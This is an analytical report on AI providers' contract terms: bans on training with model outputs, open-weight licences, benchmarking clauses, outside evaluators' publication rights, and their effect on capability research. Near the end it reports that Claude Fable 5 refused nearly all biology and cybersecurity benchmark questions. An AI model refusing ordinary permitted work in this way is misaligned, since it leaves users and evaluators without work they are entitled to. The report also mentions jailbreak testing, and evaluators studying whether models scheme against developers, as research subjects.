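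Paying a leading provider's model to grade hundreds of thousands of open-ended benchmark answers is expensive, so an evaluator could collect 20,000 grades from a strong model and train a cheaper model to grade the same way. A grader that returns only a score is arguably a classifier, so OpenAI's exemption should cover it while the evaluator uses it privately. But other researchers need the grader to check the evaluator's results, and publishing it ends the exemption. The evaluator then has to argue that the grader does not compete with OpenAI's products, even though it was built to replace calls to OpenAI's model. A grader that also explains its scores in writing is closer to the text-generating models on Anthropic's prohibited list.

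An academic might ask a model to write 1,000 physics problems, then check them and publish them as a benchmark. The academic has not trained a model, and selling physics problems is not the main business of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so publication alone should not break any of the three bans. The difficulty is that AI companies will then use the benchmark to measure and improve their own models.

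OpenAI's definitions reduce this problem. The business agreement defines "output" as what the service returns in response to the customer's own input, and states that answers generated for other users are not the customer's output. A lab that downloads the academic's questions is therefore not using its own output, even if it is also an OpenAI customer. Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party's attempt is a greater worry. The contract forbids supporting a third party's attempt to access Claude to build a rival, and a lab that only downloads a file has not accessed Claude. However, Anthropic's help page describes the rule as covering support for someone else's use of outputs to train competing models. The academic's risk is still low, because publishing questions for everybody is very different from helping a particular competitor. The risk would be higher if a rival lab had commissioned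 the questions.

### Licences for open weights

Users of an open-weight model have the model files, so the developer cannot cut off their access by closing an account and usually cannot see what they do with the model. The developer can still set conditions in the licence, and Meta has changed its conditions more than most developers have.

Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. This was stricter than a competitive-use ban because it covered non-competing models too. The Llama 3 licence kept this rule in April 2024. Three months later, with Llama 3.1, Meta dropped it and allowed developers to train other models on the outputs. In return, anyone who distributes a model trained this way must begin its name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". The Llama 4 licence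 of April 2025 kept these conditions.

The university in the example above could therefore train its chatbot on Llama 3.1's answers and publish it, provided it chose a suitable name. If it had used Llama 2, the new licence would not apply, because each licence covers only the models released under it. Meta also kept a restriction aimed at its largest rivals. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, whatever it plans to build, and Meta may refuse.

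Other developers use standard open-source licences with no conditions on outputs. The French company Mistral released its first model in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under the MIT licence and said explicitly that others could distill the model. A developer can attach different terms to its hosted service, so the licence covers only copies that people run themselves.

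Given these licences, Anthropic's statement that restrictions on training with outputs are "standard practice across the AI industry" is too broad. Such restrictions are standard among the leading American companies that sell access to closed models, but a developer who will accept a somewhat weaker model can find one whose licence permits training on its outputs.

### The reasons for the bans

Anthropic gives a commercial reason on its help page, arguing that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". These customers have paid for the outputs, but the price does not cover what a copier gains. Suppose a provider spends $500 million developing a model and charges two cents an answer. A rival can buy a million answers for $20,000. That covers the computing and perhaps a reasonable profit, but contributes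 little to the cost of developing the abilities the rival wants to copy. If many rivals did this, companies would have less reason to pay for that development.

A million answers will not reproduce the whole model, so the rival saves only part of the cost. The argument is still a good one for forbidding distillation, but it is much weaker as a reason to ban all competing products, because a start-up that builds a coding assistant on Claude keeps paying Anthropic for every answer its users receive.

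Anthropic's other reason is safety. It argues that a model trained on Claude's outputs will not have Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic cannot monitor how people use such a model. When programmers discussed the help page on Hacker News in August 2026, one asked whether a copy would also learn Claude's safe behaviour. It might learn some, but the person making the copy chooses the training examples and can leave out every refusal. The copy also does not get the filters and monitoring that run on Anthropic's servers, outside the model.

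Another commenter made the better objection that if the danger is losing the safeguards, it should not matter whether the new model competes with Anthropic, yet Anthropic permits models that do not compete. However, the permitted tools are mostly narrow, and a sentiment classifier can do little harm even without safeguards. Anthropic's list of permitted tools therefore separates dangerous from harmless models better than the word "compete" does. A ban designed only for safety would forbid models based on what they can do, whether or not they compete with anyone.

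In its 2026 posts about distillation by Chinese labs, Anthropic added a national security argument. It said that foreign labs could pass copied abilities to armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance systems, and that copying weakens American export controls on the chips needed to develop such abilities independently. This argument supports stopping certain foreign companies from copying American models, but it doesn't explain why the same clause should cover an American university. Anthropic also already has a separate policy on the countries where customers may use its services.

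### The charge of inconsistency

Many people whose work went into the models' training data find the bans hypocritical. In the Hacker News discussion, an open-source developer complained that AI companies had used open-source projects without giving credit or respecting their licences, taken books without asking the authors, and raised websites' hosting costs by collecting their pages. The developer was willing to call this fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, but claimed the same freedom to build a competitor with Claude. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of how widespread a view is, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The commercial reason for the bans is to stop others from using a company's investment without sharing the cost, yet the companies themselves relied on the unpaid work of millions of writers and programmers.

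Providers answer that the two cases fall under different legal rules. Customers agree to a contract before they receive any outputs, whereas most authors whose work the companies copied had no contract with them and had to rely on copyright. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

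The distinction explains why a company can consistently defend both positions in court, but it does not fully answer the moral complaint. Authors did not choose to go without a contract, since nobody asked them and many published their work before anyone trained language models on it. Providers could set terms because they controlled access to their models, while a programmer who posted code publicly had given up that control. Still, the complaint does not show that distillation is harmless. Someone who objects to free-riding could oppose both practices and conclude that the companies should pay for training data, rather than that customers should be free to copy models.

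A second version of the complaint concerns customers' own data. *They train on you*, a personal blog post, argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can use people's conversations to improve their models unless the users opt out, but call it an attack when someone trains a small model on Claude's outputs. This is largely accurate for consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and even then Anthropic may use conversations that the user has rated or that it has flagged for safety review. Google may use what developers submit to the free version of the Gemini API. But the argument fails for most business customers. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on their content, OpenAI promises not to use theirs without explicit agreement, and Google does not use data from the paid API to improve its products. Large-scale distillation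 usually needs the API, so providers mostly don't train on the conversations of the people best placed to copy their models.

Commenters also objected that Anthropic tells customers they own their outputs and then limits what they may do with them. Ownership and contractual limits can coexist, as when someone buys a house and promises the seller not to open a shop in it. The ownership may also be worth less than it sounds, because Anthropic and OpenAI transfer only the rights they have in the outputs, "if any", and American law generally gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote without human authorship. Anthropic also makes the transfer conditional on compliance with its terms, so a customer who breaks the competitive-use ban may not receive even those rights.

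## What AI providers' terms say about testing and publishing results

The largest AI providers limit what customers may build with their models, but their standard terms mostly leave customers free to publish what they learn about the models. DeWitt clauses appear in some smaller AI companies' terms and in special-purpose AI licences. Anthropic's and OpenAI's closest equivalents are in the contracts they negotiate with outside evaluators who see confidential information. Those contracts changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

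### The standard terms

Anthropic's terms for Claude on Amazon's cloud, which are nearly the same as its ordinary commercial terms, have no DeWitt clause. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the August 18, 2025 version. Customers may not build a competing product, resell the service, reverse engineer or duplicate it, or help anyone else do so, but the list of restrictions does not include running a benchmark or publishing the scores.

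The confidentiality clause also helps testers, because it treats a customer's prompts and Claude's answers as the customer's confidential information. A university that posts them, or scores calculated from them, therefore discloses none of Anthropic's confidential information. A tester who sees a model before its release is in a weaker position, because the clause also protects anything a customer "would reasonably understand to be confidential". Anthropic may change these terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Customers can publish today because no clause forbids it, which is less secure than the express permission Snowflake gives.

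OpenAI's and Google's competitive-use bans do not stop a university from posting benchmark scores for GPT or Gemini either. Independent firms such as Artificial Analysis publish scores for both companies' models every week, and tolerating this would be odd if the companies' standard terms required consent. This is only indirect evidence, since a provider may ignore a breach to avoid losing goodwill.

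Nobody seems to have counted benchmarking clauses in AI contracts. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions* places one such clause in a category found at 250 of 343 platforms, but the category is much too broad to show how common these clauses are. It also includes an email marketing company's rule about controlled substances and Credit Karma's right to limit where its services are available.

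People can also see a benchmarking clause where there is none. AI21 Labs, which develops language models, forbids customers to use its services or outputs to develop or improve a competing AI system. The machine-written commentary in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Competing Model Training* warns that researchers who use AI21's API for benchmarking may be in breach, and a busy university lawyer might read only that commentary. The clause itself does not mention benchmarking, and the warning would be right only for a tester who used the results to improve a competing system.

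### NVIDIA, Fireworks AI and Giotto

NVIDIA has a stricter term than Oracle's. Its evaluation licence lets people test certain NVIDIA software and models for three months, only internally and only on systems with NVIDIA chips. They may not disclose "any evaluation or test results" without NVIDIA's prior written consent. The licence is undated but was available by August 2025. It does not apply to people who get an NVIDIA model on other terms.

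The licence restricts publication in two more places. Its definition of NVIDIA's confidential information includes "any results of benchmarking or other competitive analysis", even though the tester produced them. Another clause forbids public statements about the agreement, or about any results of using the materials, without approval. The ban on disclosing test results ends when the licence expires after three months, but the confidentiality and publicity clauses continue and still restrict the tester from publishing.

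The licence also requires consent to publish tests of a "Derivative Model", which includes a fine-tuned NVIDIA model or another model trained to imitate one. Without consent, a tester therefore cannot publish evidence of what the model can do after further training. The licence bans competitive use and, separately, bans using outputs to improve any other AI model, whether or not it competes with NVIDIA's.

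Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models on its own servers for paying customers, restricts the testing itself. According to ConductAtlas, its terms of July 10, 2026 forbid using the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service", or in any other way that harms Fireworks' interests. A customer who privately compares Fireworks with another host before signing a larger contract could be in breach. The clause covers benchmarking for any purpose, although ConductAtlas' commentary describes it as covering benchmarks run "for competitive purposes". ConductAtlas described a similar restriction in April 2026, so Fireworks apparently kept it when it revised the terms in July to require arbitration.

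ConductAtlas found the wording in a copy of the terms captured on July 28. The phrase "of the Service" may narrow the clause. A researcher who uses Fireworks to test how well an open-weight model answers medical questions could argue that the test measures the model, which another company made, and not the service. That argument would fail for a comparison of speed, price or reliability. It would also be harder to make if the host had compressed the model to run it more cheaply, since the compression may have made the answers worse. Researchers who only care about the model can run the weights themselves or rent them elsewhere. Buyers choosing between hosts need the comparison most, but they can't avoid the clause this way.

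Giotto, a Swiss lab, launched models in October 2026 under a licence that reportedly forbids users to "benchmark the Model for publication" without written consent. The lab published its own comparisons with other models. Under this wording, a company could still test the model privately before adopting it. It is less clear whether a customer who tests the model for internal reasons could later publish the results. Either way, Giotto, like the database vendors, can publish favourable comparisons freely, while critics need permission to publish benchmarks in response.

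### Models rented through a cloud

Many customers get their models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and may also be subject to a second set of terms. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the seller varies by model. AWS lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude and AI21 as the seller of its own models, each with its own licence, while Amazon sells Alibaba's Qwen models, subject to Alibaba's licence for each one. AWS also refers all customers to the AWS Service Terms, which contain Amazon's reciprocity clause.

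A tester who benchmarks Claude on Bedrock therefore has one contract with no benchmarking clause and another, Amazon's, that allows publication on conditions. Amazon's conditions clearly apply if the test measures how fast Bedrock responds. If it measures how well Claude writes code, the product under test is arguably Anthropic's, but a cautious tester would assume the conditions still apply.

Amazon's condition that testers disclose everything needed to repeat the test fits AI badly. For a database, that means the data, queries and settings, but for a language model it would include the questions. Many evaluators keep their questions secret because a developer could otherwise train a model on them and raise its score without making it more capable. A tester who complied in full might have to retire the benchmark after using it once. A sensible compromise would be to publish the settings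 and some sample questions and offer Amazon the full set in confidence, but the clause as Small Datum quoted it in 2020 requires more.

Google Cloud's clause, as Cube recorded it in June 2022, was the strictest of the three because it required customers to get Google's written consent to publish results. If that clause still applies and covers models, a researcher needs consent to publish a Gemini score obtained through Google Cloud, but not the same score obtained through the Gemini API, which Google also sells directly under separate terms.

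Google's extra rule for rival clouds, which required consent even to run a test, would cover Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop models. Microsoft's term for competitors, quoted in 2021, removed the competitors' own restrictions but did not stop them from testing. Amazon's clause uses the same wording for rival clouds as for everyone else.

### Contracts with evaluators

Evaluators who want more access than an ordinary account provides have to negotiate for it. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. Companies that share this much usually want pre-publication review, the right to read, redact or approve an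 evaluator's report before it appears.

METR can also test released models without a company's help, but it relies heavily on cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, covering models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The three it wrote with no company involvement cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

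Some of METR's earlier contracts required it to submit reports for review and approval. The redactions in one case look modest. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that the removals had not affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that claim, but they know what kind of material is missing.

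For the 2026 pilot, METR obtained better terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft one week before publication, for information only, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were left out without a note.

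The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, and the two with poor safeguards withdraw after reading METR's private findings. The public report then covers only the four with decent safeguards, and readers never learn that a third of the group did badly. There is no evidence that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but METR designed the process so that outsiders would not know if one had.

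METR acknowledged feeling pressure even though the companies had no veto. To protect its relationships with them, it did not push back on most redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A commenter on the report's Substack page thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

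### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

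The companies planned to let evaluators work inside their offices, but feared that the evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing evaluators from working at two labs at once. A third person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, how a company trains a model may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model behaves dangerously.

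The companies' positions were already changing when the story appeared. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both labs wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of the two sources.

Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

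Anthropic's reply concedes a good deal. A right to approve a new firm's report is a veto, as in a DeWitt clause, and it applies to the evaluators with the least bargaining power. Inexperience is a better reason to check a report for mistakes than to let the company under evaluation decide whether it is published, just as a badly tuned database test doesn't justify giving the vendor a veto. OpenAI's position is milder, but it depends on who decides which cuts are large enough to mention.

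### New terms for METR and others

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic argued that it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

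Two news reports of the arrangement seem to conflict, but both can be true, since a company may be unable to block a report yet able to remove parts of it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

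Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers of its models, show the difference between the old and new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the announcement. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

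By November 5, Anthropic's right to redact was narrower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a disagreement that Anthropic might not have wanted made public. It accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

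That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Anthropic would have been embarrassed to block a critical review three weeks after publicly promising to let METR publish. A better test will come when an evaluator finds something that could delay a profitable release.

OpenAI took a different approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies such a period so that attackers do not learn of a weakness before the company repairs it. A fixed period only delays a report, but an open-ended one can block it indefinitely, because the company may always need more time.

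OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its protocols cover publication and disclosure periods, dispute resolution and conflicts of interest. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, was to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the pilot is OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

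*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what Transluce expected to publish from its six-week assessment and the conditions its staff would work under. This precaution takes little effort and is useful because readers can ask why if the final report omits a topic that Transluce announced.

Freedom to publish is worth less if the evaluator sees little, because a company that controls which rooms and records an evaluator can access has less need to edit the report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

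### Who has to stay silent

| Term | Who is bound | What they may not freely publish | Can readers tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's DeWitt clause | Every customer | Any benchmark result | Only if a tester announces the gap |
| NVIDIA's evaluation licence | Every licensee | Any test result, or any statement about the licence | Not without NVIDIA's approval |
| Fireworks AI's terms | Every customer | The terms forbid the benchmark itself | Only if a customer announces the gap |
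| Amazon's reciprocity clause | Every customer | Results without the details of the test | Yes, from the published details |
| METR's pilot with four companies | METR | Non-public information | Partly, since companies could leave unseen |
| METR's October review | METR | Anything Anthropic chose to remove | Yes, if the review appeared at all |
| METR's November review | METR | Non-public information | Yes, where a finding depended on it |

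Pre-publication review affects far fewer people than a DeWitt clause. When Anthropic redacts a METR report, a university with an API account can still publish its own tests of Claude. Oracle's clause applied to every customer, so nobody who had accepted the licence could publish benchmark results without Oracle's permission.

A DeWitt clause also covers a different kind of information, the results that customers produce themselves using a product anyone can buy. An evaluator inside Anthropic sees training records and unreleased models only because Anthropic has agreed to show them, and the company would probably share less if it could not protect its secrets. This is a good argument for letting companies redact specific facts, but not the evaluator's conclusions, which usually reveal no secret. For example, METR could report that a model had plausibly crossed a warning threshold without describing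 how Anthropic trained it.

Readers are best protected when evaluators always disclose how much control the company had. If METR states in every report whether a company removed anything important, readers can treat a missing statement as a warning. NVIDIA's licence prevents such disclosure, because testers who may not mention the agreement cannot explain why a product is missing from a comparison. Carey, DeWitt and Naughton were free to explain why they left ObjectStore out of their benchmark in 1993.

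Disclosure works less well against the caution METR described in its pilot. An evaluator can report that a passage was redacted, but if it avoids comparing two companies for fear of losing access to both, there is no redaction to report. Comparisons of named products made the Wisconsin benchmark useful to buyers. Oracle needed a licence term to stop such comparisons, but an evaluator's fear of losing access can prevent them without one.

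## What the terms do to independent capability elicitation

Most university groups and small non-profits have no negotiated contract with the developer of the model they study, so they work under its standard terms. Those terms allow most capability elicitation, but they cause problems for evaluators who want to use the model's answers as training data or test its safeguards. Nobody seems to have counted the studies that researchers dropped because of these problems. In the best-documented case, from June 2026, the obstacle was a rule about storing data rather than a ban on benchmarking or competition.

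### A study, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to know how well a closed model can find security flaws in software. The team has 200 test programs, an API account and no special arrangement with the provider.

The elicitation starts with a script that sends each program to the model and saves the reply. This is plainly allowed through the API, since customers buy API access to automate their requests. Running the same script on the chat website would breach OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms.

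Next the team rewrites its prompts, lets the model run the programs, and builds a scaffold that makes the model check its own findings. Paying customers do this every day, and OpenAI's and Google's bans don't cover it because a scaffold is not a model. Anthropic's ban also covers competing products, so the team is safe while it uses the scaffold only to measure the model, but its position is doubtful if the scaffold becomes a security tool that somebody could buy.

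If the team tries five set-ups and gives the model 20 attempts at each program, it makes 20,000 attempts. None of the three bans limits the number of attempts, but a provider may mistake the traffic for distillation and close the account.

Fine-tuning is possible only if the provider sells it, as OpenAI does. Even then, the training examples have to comply with the provider's usage policy, which may forbid the examples that a team studying hacking most needs.

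Reading 20,000 reports by hand would take months, so the team may want to train a cheap grader on a few thousand of the model's own judgements. It is doubtful that the terms allow this, especially once the team publishes the grader. The team may also want to train a small text-writing model on the answers, to see how much of the hacking ability it picks up. Anthropic's guidance on outputs forbids this without Anthropic's permission, and OpenAI's and Google's bans apply if the small model counts as a competitor. Anthropic defends its ban partly by arguing that copied models are dangerous, but an outsider who wanted to test that claim on Claude would need Anthropic's consent.

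Restrictions on training are widespread but not universal. In April 2024, Klyman found that 6 of 30 developers banned training on their models' outputs, 16 banned building a competing service, and 8 had no explicit ban of either kind. AIAL's *Terms of (Ab)Use*, an undated comparison of the consumer terms of six chatbots, reports that only DeepSeek lets users train on outputs. This slightly overstates the restriction in OpenAI's consumer terms, which covers only models that compete with its own.

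The model will eventually refuse some tasks. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, the team has to test whether the refusals hold. The terms bar this step most clearly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking, or getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. AIAL found explicit prohibitions in every set of terms it compared except Google's. A team can do this work safely only with permission or under a research exemption.

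The final step, publishing scores, raises no difficulty under the leading providers' standard terms. Publishing full transcripts is mostly safe too. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, routinely posts models' outputs on its public tasks. Publishing a very large set of model answers is less clearly safe, because a rival could train on it and the provider would then have a contractual complaint only against the team.

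| Step | Term it meets | Position for an ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prompting | Consumer limits on automated use | Allowed through the API, barred on chat websites |
| Tuning prompts and tools | Bans on competing products | Allowed, but doubtful if the scaffold becomes a product |
| Repeated sampling | No specific clause in the three bans | Allowed, with some risk of a mistaken suspension |
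| Fine-tuning | Usage policy | Allowed where the provider sells it, within the usage policy |
| Training a grader | Competitive-use ban | Doubtful, more so once published |
| Training a small text-writing model | Competitive-use ban | Barred by Anthropic without permission, doubtful elsewhere |
| Testing safeguards | Usage policy | Barred by most providers without permission or an exemption |
| Publishing scores | None at the leading providers | Allowed |
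| Publishing large sets of answers | Anthropic's rule on helping others compete | Probably allowed, but untested |

### A scaffold is also a product

The doubt about scaffolds matters because the software around a model can determine whether an ability shows up at all. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of simple puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on using no more moves than a first-time human player.

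In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. The Decoder reported that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model through the company's own API with two features switched on. One kept the earlier reasoning, and the other summarised old material when the record of the game grew too long. With both on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official test.

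Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), an outside team, went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They built a scaffold that has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Sol's official score on the public games was 13.3 percent, and with the scaffold it reached 95.4 percent. A combination of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, reached 99 percent. The team didn't change the models themselves. It reran low-scoring games at a higher setting or with a stronger model and kept the better score for each, which inflates the totals somewhat but can't explain a rise of 82 points.

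ARC Prize defended its plain set-up by saying that provider-specific settings would make comparisons between models unfair. That is a good reason for a ranking, but anyone who took 7.8 percent as the limit of Sol's ability badly underestimated it. ARC Prize now allows two kinds of result, one with a standard interface and one with the provider's own features. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent for that model in September with the standard interface, while its results table shows 99.95 percent for GPT-6, presumably with OpenAI's features.

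The two settings that tripled OpenAI's score are features of a commercial API. A scaffold that lets a model learn an unfamiliar game could probably be adapted to let it learn unfamiliar software, and companies sell agents that do this. An evaluator who elicits an ability well has therefore done much of the work of building a product, even if no one intends to sell it.

Under Anthropic's ban on building competing products, a breach therefore depends largely on what the customer intends. A doctoral student might, for example, build a scaffold to measure how well Claude repairs software, publish the code with the results, and a year later found a company to sell an improved version. The research was probably within the terms if the student thought of the company only after the thesis, but the same use of Claude was arguably a breach if the student had the idea from the start. Neither the student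 nor Anthropic could show from the account's records when the student had the idea.

A start-up may test a model only to improve its own product and then publish the best available evidence of what the model can do. A ban based on purpose treats that start-up worse than an academic who runs the same tests less thoroughly.

A rule that named the forbidden act would be easier to follow. If a provider forbade customers to train general text-writing models on its outputs but allowed scaffolds, an evaluator could tell before starting whether a study was within the terms. Providers would lose some protection, because rivals could benefit from a model without training directly on its answers. But a provider worried mainly about distillation would lose very little by exempting scaffolds built to measure a model.

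### How much research the terms discourage

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful or useful work because they fear the consequences. There is a good deal of testimony that AI companies' terms have this effect, but hardly any measurement of it.

Klyman reviewed the policies of 30 developers line by line and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. The study shows that an evaluator who works with several models faces several different sets of rules, but it didn't measure how people respond to those rules, so it can't show that anyone gave up a project. The counts are also more than two years old, and Meta, one of the six developers that banned training on outputs, dropped its ban three months after the survey.

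Klyman drew on transparency reports from 14 developers in May 2024 to examine how they enforced their policies. Ten gave at least some general information about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users reasons. An evaluator testing models from the other seven could not find out in advance whether a suspension would come with an explanation. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The developers were more open than those the Stanford group had studied in 2023, although the two groups of companies were not the same.

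Longpre and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public interest research. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done.

The safe harbor paper describes a case involving Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen, working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, showed that the generator would produce close copies of images from films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made opening a new account difficult. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so the report of the best-documented suspension comes from the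 person suspended, though that doesn't make it unreliable. The case also concerned copyright rather than a test of the model's capabilities.

The paper's wider claims that the terms chill research rest on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. According to those conversations, researchers delayed projects, chose milder subjects than they thought important, or shared findings only with close contacts. The authors call this an "imperfect sample" because it leaves out everyone who decided against such research, so it could understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, since people who join a campaign for legal protection are probably more worried than most. The authors also note that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

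They also observed that most of this research used OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama, and that researchers liked Llama because nobody could close their account for testing it. This is consistent with the terms pushing evaluators away from closed models, but Llama was also free and researchers could look inside it, so the pattern would probably exist without any restrictive terms.

Later statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Henderson and Lemley write that such terms "chill good faith research", but their paper is a legal analysis, not a study of researchers. Henderson and Klyman also co-wrote the safe harbor paper, so the three works are not independent sources. The open letter that accompanied the proposal had over 350 signers, which shows that the concern was widely shared but not how many signers had changed their plans.

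Research on social media offers a slightly better model. In 2023 more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from its owner, Elon Musk. Their answers were still self-reported, but they concerned specific decisions to stop. A similar survey of AI evaluators could ask which tests they had planned in the past year, which they had dropped, and whether the reason was a contract, cost or lack of time. Klyman suggested collecting data on enforcement by surveying users, asking them to donate their chat records, or working with the companies. Without such data, it is reasonable to believe that the terms discourage some research, particularly on safeguards, but there is no sound basis for estimating how much.

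### Claude Fable 5 and the private questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model with added safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter that month, described two obstacles that evaluators soon ran into. Software screened every prompt for certain sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

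When the screening flagged a prompt sent through the API, the evaluator got a refusal and could choose to send the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.6 percent when Vals counted each refusal as wrong, which moved it from second place to 94th.

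Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability in science, because the higher one includes another model's work and the lower one counts blocked questions as ones Fable 5 could not answer. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports separate scores based on such a search. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 was also used, though the second group may also have been harder.

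ARC Prize's difficulty was with data retention. Its tests are meant to show whether a model can work out something new, so they don't work if the model has already seen the questions. ARC Prize publishes some tasks and keeps others secret, but to test a closed model it must send these "semi-private" tasks to the provider's servers. Its policy requires every provider to agree not to retain this data. ARC Prize still expects a little leakage over time, so it compares models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks to detect it. It also replaces its benchmarks roughly once a year.

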